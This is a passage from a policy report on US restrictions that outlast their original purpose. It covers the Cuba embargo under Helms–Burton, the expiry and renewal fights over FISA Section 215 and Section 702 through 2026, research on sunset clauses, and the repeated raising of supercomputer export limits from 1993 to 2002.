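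The reasons given in the 1996 Act, which remain in the U.S. Code's *Title 22* (2024), include repression, drug trafficking, the threat of mass migration and the seizure of American property. Congress also found that Cuba's economy had shrunk by at least 60% in five years, partly because it had lost Soviet subsidies of $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Congress concluded that the Castro government was "vulnerable to international economic pressure". Although the Soviet collapse had removed one reason for the embargo, it gave Congress a new one, because sanctions now seemed more likely to work.

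### How Helms–Burton codified the embargo

Until 1996 a president could have lifted most of the embargo alone. Helms–Burton wrote it into statute as it stood on 1 March 1996, including the Treasury regulations, and provided that it would remain in effect until Cuba passed through two stages:

1. The president may suspend the embargo after determining that a "transition government" is in power. Such a government must have legalised all political activity, freed all political prisoners, dissolved the state security department and promised free elections within 18 months. It must not include Fidel Castro or his brother Raúl. Congress can cancel the suspension by a joint resolution.
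2. The president must end the embargo after determining that a democratically elected government is in power. Besides holding free elections, that government must be moving substantially towards a market economy and have made demonstrable progress in returning property taken from American citizens, or in paying them full compensation.

These conditions were stricter than the ones Congress had set four years earlier. The 1992 Act had also required free elections, respect for civil liberties and movement towards a free market before a president took steps to end the embargo. But it did not exclude anyone by name or make the return of property a condition.

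### What Obama could and could not change

In December 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would move towards normal relations with Cuba, and acknowledged that he had no authority to lift the embargo. He could still change much of it, because when Congress codified the embargo regulations it also codified the Treasury's power to grant exceptions. The regulations prohibit transactions "except as specifically authorized by the Secretary of the Treasury".

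| Restriction | Legal source | What the president could do without Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Listing as a state sponsor of terrorism | Export Administration Act of 1979 and other laws | Remove it, as Obama did in May 2015 |
| Non-tourist travel, remittances, banking and telecoms | Treasury and Commerce regulations | License more of it, as Obama did in five rounds of changes |
| The 180-day rule for ships | 1992 Act | License exceptions, as Obama did for low-technology goods in October 2016 |
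| Lawsuits over confiscated property | 1996 Act | Suspend them for six months at a time |
| Tourist travel | Trade sanctions law of 2000 | Nothing |
| American credit for food exports | Trade sanctions law of 2000 | Nothing |
| The embargo as a whole | 1996 Act | Nothing, until he determined that a transition government was in power |

Obama also restored diplomatic relations in July 2015. But a president can prohibit dealings that a predecessor licensed. In 2017 President Trump banned dealings with companies controlled by the Cuban military and ended individual "people-to-people" trips, though he left most of Obama's changes in place. In 2019 he let the property lawsuits begin, after presidents had suspended them for more than twenty years.

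### The yearly determination

Part of the embargo's legal basis also expires unless the president renews it each year. The embargo's financial rules rest partly on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents invoked for Cuba under an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War, as Casey and colleagues report. In 1977 Congress restricted the Act to wartime but let existing uses continue for Cuba, North Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia, subject to this annual renewal. Cuba is the only one of the four still covered, according to Xinhua's *Cuba condena prórroga de sanciones de EEUU hasta septiembre de 2027* (2026).

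To renew these powers, the president needs only to determine that doing so is in the national interest. The latest determination, printed in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2026), is dated 20 August 2026 and extends the powers to 14 September 2027. Apart from an instruction to publish it, it is three sentences long and gives no reason beyond the national interest. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the Exercise of Certain Authorities* (2025) is worded almost identically. According to 14ymedio's *El canciller cubano califica de "política genocida" la renovación del embargo* (2026), all of Trump's predecessors gave the same justification, including Obama, who signed renewals while he was easing the embargo.

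Refusing to renew would not end the embargo, because Helms–Burton separately keeps the regulations in effect. A president who wants to relax them may even have a reason to renew, since the Treasury's power to license exceptions comes partly from the 1917 Act. The September renewal is therefore a poor occasion for reconsidering the policy. Congress decides whether the embargo should continue, and it has no deadline for doing so.

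### The embargo in 2026

The United States has tightened the embargo sharply this year. In January it captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and stopped the Venezuelan oil shipments that Cuba had relied on. On 29 January President Trump declared a new national emergency over Cuba and set up a system for imposing tariffs on countries that supply it with oil. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Toward Cuba* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court was then considering whether emergency powers allow tariffs. Cuba had three nationwide blackouts in March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's 'Maximum Pressure' Campaign on Cuba, Explained*. American officials described their aim as political and economic liberalisation, possibly including the removal of President Miguel Díaz-Canel.

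Later measures reached foreign companies. The Canadian company Sherritt pulled out of a mining venture in Cuba because of them, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *US expands embargo on Cuba as secondary sanctions pose new risks*. Silva's *Five Paths for Cuba After the US Midterms* (2026) reports that the US added sanctions on 5 November. A week earlier, the UN General Assembly had condemned the embargo for the 34th year. PBS News' *UN condemns U.S. economic embargo of Cuba though more nations sit out* (2026) reports that, after an American campaign, several countries opposed the resolution or sat out the vote for the first time.

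Bills from Senator Ron Wyden and Representative James McGovern would repeal the 1992 and 1996 Acts, while another pending bill, the FORCE Act, would keep Cuba on the terrorism list until it met the Helms–Burton conditions for a transition government. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a repeal (Castillo, 2026, *U.S. Congressional Agenda 2027*). The historian Michael Bustamante doubts that the election will necessarily reduce the pressure on Cuba (Castillo, 2026, *Will a Democratic Congress Halt Trump's Pressure on Cuba?*).

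### Why the restrictions lasted

One explanation is that new reasons replaced the old ones. This fits Cuba well. In the 1990s, the case for the embargo shifted from Cuba's Soviet alliance to democracy, migration and property, and supporters now also cite Cuba's ties with China, Russia and Iran. But some old reasons remain, since the property dispute that began in 1960 is still unsettled and Cuba is still a one-party state. The explanation is weaker for Russia. Some members of Congress came to value Jackson–Vanik as a symbol or as leverage, but no new purpose had enough support to be written into the law.

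Another explanation is that an organised constituency defended the measure. Russia's case counts strongly against this as a general rule, because the constituency behind the amendment asked for Russia to be released from it in 2001 and Congress took eleven more years to act. The amendment survived because nobody gained much from repealing it. The explanation fits Cuba better. In *What Do the Midterms Mean for Cuba?*, Dominguez (2026), who opposes the embargo, lists Cuban American Republicans from Florida who defend it and several Florida Democrats who have voted with them. The embargo laws have also strengthened that constituency. The 1996 Act lets Americans sue companies that use their confiscated property, in some cases for three times its value, so these claimants lose something if the embargo ends on easy terms. The 1992 Act requires the Treasury to keep an enforcement office in Miami.

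The third explanation is that Congress wrote an exit condition that the other country could hardly meet. This is plainly wrong for Russia, which met its condition early and kept meeting it, but largely right for Cuba. Before the president could suspend the embargo, the Cuban government would have to dismantle its security service and risk losing power in an election, and the Act offers nothing for partial compliance. Defenders reply that Congress intended this because it wanted a new government, and said so. Even if so, the condition gives reformers within the present Cuban system little reason to begin reforms.

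No single explanation covers both cases. Cuba had all three obstacles, and Russia had only a weak form of the first. But in both cases, ending the restriction required a new decision in Washington, and for long periods nobody who could make that decision had a pressing reason to do so.

### Whether a restriction may serve a second purpose

A restriction that has lost its first purpose may still be worth keeping. If Congress would pass the same measure today for a different reason, repealing it only to pass it again would waste time. Some groups made this argument for keeping Central Asian countries under Jackson–Vanik. In 2020 two human rights organisations urged senators to press the State Department to stop certifying Tajikistan, where conditions were getting worse. Ford Maldonado (2026), in *The Dictatorship Next Door*, argues for a hard line on Cuba because of its repression and its alliances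 with American adversaries, both of which continue today.

The argument is stronger for Cuba, because Congress debated its new reasons, wrote them down and voted on them in 1996, so critics can dispute them on their merits. For example, DePetris (2026) argues in *Move on from Washington's outdated Cuba policy* that the pressure has failed to change Cuba's politics and has pushed the country towards China and Russia. Congress never held such a vote on Jackson–Vanik's second purpose. The law was also poorly suited to that purpose, because a threat to raise tariffs over human rights had little force when presidents certified every six months that Russia had met the legal condition. When Congress had to say what it wanted from Russia in 2012, it chose sanctions on particular officials instead of tariffs on the whole country.

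Congress suspended Russia's permanent normal trade status within about six weeks of the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so it had not needed to keep Jackson–Vanik in reserve.

### Who must act when a condition is met

Each law had part of a working procedure for ending its restrictions. Jackson–Vanik set a condition that a country could meet and required the president to report on it twice a year, but a favourable report led only to another report. Helms–Burton requires the president to end the embargo once he determines that Cuba has a democratically elected government, but its exit provisions set no date by which he must consider the question. The Act does require yearly reports on other countries' trade with Cuba.

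A condition for ending a measure has no effect unless someone must act when it is met. Suppose the 1974 law had released any country that presidents found fully compliant for five years in a row, unless Congress voted to keep the restriction. Russia would have been free of the restriction in September 1999, thirteen years earlier than it was, and a member of Congress who wanted to keep it for some other reason would have had to win a vote on that reason.

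The same gap could appear if Congress wrote a chip control into statute "until China can supply its own chips". The law would also need to require an official to report on Chinese production by a set date, and to specify what happens to the control if the official finds the condition met or fails to report.

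## US surveillance powers with expiry dates, and what studies of sunset clauses find

Two of the most disputed US surveillance powers had expiry dates, so Congress had to vote repeatedly to keep them, whereas the trade restrictions on Russia and Cuba continued without a vote. One was Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which the National Security Agency (NSA) used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed it several times, narrowed it in 2015 and let it lapse in 2020. The other is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. It lapsed in June 2026, although court orders allow collection to continue until March 2027. When a deadline fell while the main facts were secret, Congress changed little. It made more changes at deadlines that followed leaks and independent reviews.

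### Section 215 while its main use was secret

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), about half of its powers were due to end on 31 December 2005. Congress extended these powers briefly, then renewed most of them in March 2006. It made most of the renewed powers permanent but gave Section 215 a new expiry date at the end of 2009.

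Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA court, which supervises intelligence surveillance in secret, to order a company to hand over records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The 2006 renewal let companies challenge these orders and required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit their use. Congress then extended the section briefly and renewed it in 2010 and again in 2011, the second time until 1 June 2015, without changing anything of substance.

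Few outsiders knew at the time that, from 2006, the FISA court had read the word "relevant" in the section so broadly that phone companies had to give the NSA daily records of millions of Americans' calls. The records showed numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Members of Congress could read about the programme in a classified paper, but many voted without seeing it. Congress therefore met its deadlines in 2010 and 2011 without a real debate on the section's most important use.

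### How Section 215 changed in 2015 and lapsed in 2020

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the phone-records programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can read classified files, then examined it. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection.

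Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired on 1 June 2015. The next day Congress restored it in the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection. After that, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to obtain those connected to a particular suspect's number.

The leak and the board's report supplied the evidence, but the deadline probably decided when Congress acted on it. In November 2014, more than six months before the expiry date, a similar bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed in the Senate. When the deadline came, senators passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 to 32. The majority leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew the section unchanged but lacked the votes. If the section had been permanent, he could have kept it by doing nothing. Gersen notes that Elbridge Gerry made the same argument in the First Congress, warning that a president or a single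 house could block the repeal of a law without an expiry date.

In 2018 the NSA deleted the records it had collected under the narrower system since 2015, because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It stopped using the system early in 2019. The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million and had led to one significant investigation. The House and Senate each passed a bill that would have repealed the NSA's power to obtain phone records this way.

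Neither bill became law. President Trump, angry about FBI surveillance of a former adviser to his 2016 campaign, threatened a veto, and the House dropped the measure. All of Section 215 had already lapsed on 15 March 2020, including the ordinary power to obtain business records, which large majorities in both houses had voted to keep. The FBI could still use the old power in investigations begun before then. Congress had decided to end the phone-records system because of the evidence, but the rest of the section lapsed because of an unrelated dispute.

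### Section 702 before 2026

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 to give a legal basis to parts of a surveillance programme that President George W. Bush had created. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that when agencies intercept a foreigner's messages, they also collect those of any American in contact with that person. FBI analysts can then search the stored messages for an American's name. Critics want to require the FBI to get a warrant before it looks at Americans' messages, while officials say a warrant is legally unnecessary and too cumbersome.

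| Expiry date | What Congress did | What changed | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Renewed it for five years | Nothing of substance | Little in public; the agencies said they could not estimate how many Americans' messages they held |
| December 2017 | Renewed it in January 2018 for six years, after a short extension | The FBI needed a court order to read Americans' messages in some criminal cases | Snowden's documents, the oversight board's 2014 report and declassified court opinions |
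| December 2023 | Renewed it in April 2024 for two years, after a short extension | Stricter approval rules for FBI searches, but more kinds of company had to assist | Court findings of improper FBI searches and a second board report |
| April 2026 | Passed two short extensions, then let it lapse | Nothing | Mostly evidence from before the 2024 renewal |

During the 2024 renewal, a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The Senate then passed the renewal within minutes of the midnight deadline. California Insider's *Congress grapples with spy law renewal as deadline looms* records the Senate vote as 60 to 34. Members had learned that FBI analysts had improperly searched for people connected with the racial justice protests of 2020 and the Capitol riot of January 2021.

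The oversight board judged the Section 702 programme valuable in its 2014 report and did not call for an end to it. Six months earlier, the board had dismissed the phone-records programme as of little use. The modest changes of 2018 and 2024 therefore do not by themselves show that the reviews failed, because reviewers can find good reasons to keep a power.

### The deadlines of 2026

The two-year renewal ran out on 20 April 2026. President Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes and cited the military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Leaves Contentious Spy Law on the Brink of Expiration* (2026). Members of both parties insisted on at least a warrant requirement, according to *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned on their side.

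On 17 April a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one failed in the House. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026) reports that twenty Republicans blocked the 18-month renewal, although four Democrats sided with the Speaker. Congress extended the section only until 30 April. The article quotes the view that a stopgap "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", presumably because reformers have more bargaining power when a lapse is threatened than after it happens.

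The House passed a three-year renewal on 29 April by 235 to 191. The bill increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches involving Americans' information, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026), and both chambers agreed on a second extension, to 12 June. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called such extensions "a regular ritual for the Hill".

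The next attempt failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in a procedural vote against moving ahead, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). These Republicans wanted changes to the power. Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew his recent choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known experience in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for a recess, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The section lapsed at the end of the next day. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for trying to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass.

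None of these disputes depended on new evidence about what Section 702 achieved. Officials said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it and credited it with helping to find the al-Qaeda leader killed in 2022. Critics cited the improper FBI searches. Much of this was already known in 2024. The quarrel over Pulte still had some relevance, because legislators deciding whether to grant a secret power have good reason to ask who will run it.

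### Why the lapse has not yet stopped collection

The FISA court authorises collection under Section 702 for a year at a time. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that an authorisation stays valid for its full term even if the statute lapses, and that companies must keep handing over messages. The court issued its latest order in March 2026, a month before the April deadline, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Some lawmakers fear that companies will challenge the orders in court and stop complying while the cases are pending, though people on all sides expect such challenges to fail.

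This fallback has a fixed end, unlike the yearly emergency declarations that kept export controls in force. Once the court's one-year approval expires, only Congress can restore Section 702.

The effective deadline has therefore moved from June 2026 to March 2027, and an election has since changed Congress. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds plans to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the Democratic majorities take office in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act this year because he expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 20 November, Congress had not renewed Section 702.

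### Whether an expiry date makes Congress learn

In theory, temporary laws help legislators learn. Congress knows least about a new danger just after it appears, which is also when the public most wants action. Gersen argues that a temporary law lets legislators respond at once but put off the long-term decision until they know more and alarm has faded. Lobbyists also have to come back for a renewal, so legislators can punish those who misled them the first time. He therefore recommends temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks. Where the first decision is likely to be right, an expiry date mostly adds the work of passing the law again.

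Gersen tests the theory on laws passed after the September 2001 attacks, mainly the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The case study has no comparison group of permanent laws. The attacks had cost insurers an estimated $30 billion to $60 billion, and reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, said they would stop covering terrorism. The Act required the federal government to share insurers' losses from any further attacks over the next three years.

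The results were mixed. Congress took about fifteen months to pass the Act, and by then private cover had started to return, so the law was hardly a hasty response that needed correcting later. The prospect of a renewal debate did not make lobbyists candid either. Industry witnesses told Congress that private markets could readily insure natural disasters but not terrorism. They did not dwell on the fact that insurers had asked three successive Congresses for a similar federal guarantee against natural disasters. In 2005 Congress renewed the programme with another expiry date and made a small change, requiring losses to be higher before the government would pay.

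Gersen also notes that it can be hard to learn from a temporary law, because people may behave differently when they expect it to end. If insurers treat a federal guarantee as a three-year measure, their behaviour in those years is weak evidence of how they would act under a permanent one. The same would apply to a two-year ban on chip sales. A Chinese data-centre company might wait for the ban to end, whereas it might rebuild its software around Chinese chips if the ban were permanent.

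The surveillance renewals only partly support the claim that sunset clauses help legislators learn. In 2010, 2011 and 2012, Congress renewed expiring powers without substantive change, while outsiders knew little about how the agencies used them. Every full renewal after Snowden's leak made some change, but most of the new information came from the leak, a court ruling and an independent board. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote on the powers again.

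### Whether an expiry date eases passage and then becomes a formality

A more sceptical theory is that legislators add a sunset clause to win over opponents and then renew the law out of habit. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether sunset clauses win over opponents. They cite Fagan and Bilgel (2015), who studied the Congress of 2007 to 2009, as evidence that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. But comparing real bills may mislead, because sponsors who offer a sunset clause may also offer other concessions.

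Underhill and Ayres avoided this problem with an experiment. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The law was liberal, conservative or neutral. It had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation of the law. This made 18 versions, with an average of about 91 readers each.

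Underhill and Ayres found that sunset clauses did not raise support overall. The clauses made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. They call this one-sided willingness to compromise a "sucker" effect. Liberals who read a conservative law with a sunset clause also had more faith in its sponsors' intentions and more confidence that a future Congress would change the law if it failed.

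The experiment is good evidence about how ordinary people react to a sunset clause in a health law, but weaker evidence about Congress, where members bargain over the details and know how renewals work. It also did not test a security law, which may divide each party internally, as Section 702 does. The liberal–conservative difference came from one survey in 2019, and Underhill and Ayres offer only tentative explanations for it.

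How much opponents gain from a sunset clause depends on what they expect at the deadline. Gersen starts with a law that gives its supporters a benefit v every year, where a benefit one year later is worth only a fraction δ as much. If the law is permanent, it is worth v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, that is 10v. A law that lasts three years and then ends is worth v + 0.9v + 0.81v, or 2.71v. This simple case leaves out renewal, but one can add it. If Congress renews the law for another three years with probability r at each deadline, the law is worth

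2.71v / (1 − 0.729r),

where 0.729 is 0.9 cubed. With an even chance of renewal, the law is worth about 4.3v, less than half as much as a permanent one. With a 95% chance, it is worth about 8.8v, so the sunset clause has taken away only 12% of the value. Opponents who accept a law for the sake of its expiry date have gained little if everyone expects Congress to renew it.

The tax cuts of 2017 fit the sceptical theory well. Underhill and Ayres note that the law was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, but would have cost $2.2 trillion without its expiry dates. A budget watchdog warned at the time that Congress would probably extend the expiring cuts, and in 2025 Congress made most of them permanent.

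Other temporary laws did end. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, expired in 1801 after its opponents won power. A federal ban on certain assault weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. Sections 215 and 702 lapsed too. The surveillance powers fit the description "renewed by habit" fairly well up to 2012, but they have not fit it since then.

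### What state agency sunsets can show

The largest trial of sunset clauses took place in the American states, many of which passed laws in the late 1970s that would close regulatory agencies on a set date unless the legislature renewed them. Gersen reports that these laws soon lost support because the reviews required a great deal of work from agencies and committees and produced little visible benefit. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. A study of Tennessee was more favourable and found that legislators there reviewed agencies more often.

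The states' experience is weak evidence about security policy. If a state closes the board that licenses barbers, the consequences are small and visible, and the legislature can reopen it the next year. Legislators who let a security power lapse risk blame for the next attack, which makes renewal more likely. The agency that wants the power also controls most of the evidence about its value, which makes an informed decision harder. Still, the state record suggests that reviewing everything on a timetable uses up attention that legislators could give to the few policies that need it.

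### Conditions for a useful deadline

Disclosure seems to matter most. Without it, Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 with a false understanding of what the section did. But Snowden's leak affected every later renewal of both powers, so those renewals are hardly independent cases. Disclosure should be easier for chip controls than for surveillance, because much of the evidence, such as chip sales and the abilities of new AI models, is already public.

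Independent review made the disclosures more useful. The oversight board could assess classified claims of success that the public and most of Congress could not check, and it reached different conclusions about two programmes run by the same agency. The timing of its reports on phone records also helped, as they came out 17 months before the 2015 deadline and a few weeks before the 2020 deadline. But this kind of review is easy to disable. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

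The third condition is a credible prospect that the power will lapse if Congress does not act. Reformers got the USA Freedom Act through the Senate in 2015 because Section 215 was about to expire and the court approvals behind the phone-records programme lasted only about 90 days. An immediate lapse also has drawbacks. In 2020, it took away an ordinary FBI investigative power that most of Congress supported. Section 702's fallback is a compromise, because it gives Congress up to a year to settle its differences but the executive cannot extend it alone.

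## Export limits on fast computers, 1993 to 2006: a threshold raised again and again

US limits on exports of fast computers had no expiry date, but Bill Clinton and George W. Bush raised the limit for countries such as China and Russia seven times between 1993 and January 2002, to almost a thousand times its original level. From late 1997, a statute required the president to justify each increase to Congress and then wait before it took effect. Congress's auditors found every justification they reviewed inadequate, yet all the increases took effect. The limits roughly kept up with the computer market, but officials never settled which military uses the limits were meant to prevent.

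### The measure and the country tiers

The Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which it calculated from a machine's design, mainly the clock speed of its processors. A fast desktop chip scored about 2,000 MTOPS in 1999. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000.

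In the early 1990s there were few supercomputers and American firms made nearly all of them, so one limit was enough. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer without a licence to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included Latin America and South Korea. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, and its limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

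| Date of decision | Limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 | 190,000, from March 2002 |

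The separate limits were hard to apply because, from 1996, the exporter had to decide whether a buyer was civilian, and many Chinese state companies had close ties to the army. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army. The machine went back to the United States that November. The administration dropped the distinction in August 2000, though exporters still needed a licence to sell any computer to a buyer linked to weapons proliferation.

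### The notification rule of 1997

Reports that Russia and China had got round the 1996 rules alarmed Congress. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained IBM computers without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty in the case and paid an $8.5 million fine. Clinton twice threatened to veto tighter controls, but signed them on 18 November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

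The U.S. Code still prints the rule under the title *War and National Defense*. It works in four steps:

1. An exporter must notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country.
2. Commerce passes the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency within 24 hours. They and Commerce have ten days to object.
3. If any of them objects, the exporter needs a licence. If none does, the sale can go ahead.
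4. The president may raise the 2,000 level, but must first send Congress a report justifying the new level and then wait.

The report must cover how far other countries can supply computers between the old and new levels, all potential military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on US national security. The president can also remove a country from tier 3 after 120 days' notice, unless it is a nuclear-weapon state outside NATO, which rules out Russia and China.

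At first, a new notice level could take effect only 180 days after the president sent the report, and it did so unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Clinton announced an increase in July 1999, for example, and Congress had until 23 January 2000 to review it, according to a U.S. House hearing. He raised the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately, so for six months an exporter could sell them a computer rated at 12,000 MTOPS without a licence but still had to give notice of the sale.

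Computer exporters supported a shorter wait, as a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 records, and in October that year Congress cut it to 60 days. Dates in the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) help explain why. Clinton reported an increase to 28,000 on 31 August 2000, but under the old wait it did not apply to notices until 28 February 2001. By then he had reported the next increase, to 85,000, which took effect under the shorter wait on 20 March. The 28,000 level for notices was therefore in force for less than three weeks.

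The rule seldom led to a licence requirement. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a licence because of the buyer or the intended use.

### Foreign availability

Foreign availability is the usual test of whether an export control can work. Under the Export Administration Act, a product counted as available abroad if buyers could get comparable goods from outside the United States, without restriction and in large enough quantities to defeat the control. When such a product is controlled, American firms lose sales and adversaries are denied nothing.

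The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress and was then called the General Accounting Office, found little evidence that fast computers met it. The 1996 reform relied heavily on a Stanford University study, commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticises the study for giving no empirical evidence for this. GAO found that subsidiaries of American firms, which had to obey US rules, dominated foreign markets. Their main rivals were three Japanese companies, and Japan had similar controls. It concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above even 2,000 MTOPS from unrestricted foreign sources.

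The administration used a looser test, arguing that some computers were so "widely available" as to be "uncontrollable", whoever made them. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) notes that neither term was defined in law or regulation. Defense officials told GAO that manufacturers would make millions of computers with four and eight processors. But an industry study that the government had used predicted about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000.

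The looser test was still reasonable up to a point. In 1999 American companies could sell individual processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence, along with most of the other parts needed to build a larger machine. A determined buyer could therefore assemble much of the computing power that the limits were meant to block. But most of this supply came from American companies, and the United States had chosen not to restrict it. Controlling every desktop processor would have been very costly, and officials may have been right not to try, but they did not show Congress how they had weighed that cost.

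In January 2002 the administration justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. The rule in the Federal Register (2002) cites "the widespread availability of computers". The forecast proved wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one of the ten companies named in the president's report was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw little software or demand for it. The forecast came from the computer industry, whose lobby group had asked for the increase in August 2001. Commerce could have formally assessed foreign availability, but senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources.

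The increase also put the United States ahead of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls. The group's limit was still 28,000. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. But the partners soon followed, revising their list in December 2002, and the United States put the change into its own rules a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

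### Which military uses mattered

Studies for the government had identified many military uses of fast computers. Engineers used machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS to design the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft. Simulations of nuclear blasts ran on machines of about 10,000 to 21,000 MTOPS, and three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons on machines of 46,000 to 76,000. From January 2001, companies could sell computers faster than any of these to China without a licence.

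The 1997 rule required the president to address every such use, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted only 22 in the report that justified the 28,000 limit. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 uses on computers up to that speed. The Defense officials who wrote this part of the report took their information from the study but covered only three of its ten categories. They told GAO they lacked the resources for an independent review.

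Officials also had a more principled objection to listing the uses. The president's report of July 1999 concluded that the armed forces used computers of every speed, so no limit could separate harmless machines from dangerous ones. McLoughlin and Fergusson give the example of the F-22 fighter, whose designers used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS. By 2006 the Defense Department was calling a complete list of military uses impractical, though it had not asked Congress to drop the requirement.

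This objection is sound. If computers of every speed have military uses, a list of uses cannot determine the right limit. But officials then needed another basis for choosing a limit, such as delaying a Chinese weapon by a certain number of years. In *Export Controls*, his testimony to the Senate, GAO official Johnson (2000) asked the administration whether the aim was to keep an advantage in weapons already in service, to slow an adversary's research, or both. He added that a proper analysis might justify higher limits.

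Some of the evidence for such an analysis existed. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme more than others, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests, because simulations can partly replace tests. Its nuclear security agency reported in 2001 that machines with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapon designers. The export limit was already 85,000 MTOPS for most of that year, and the administration then raised it to 190,000. Defense officials told GAO they had chosen that figure because of the market and what they believed they could control. Computers up to that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

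### How clusters defeated a limit on each machine

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers networked to work on one problem, which must divide into parts that the machines can solve at the same time. The export limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could import many computers below the limit and connect them after delivery.

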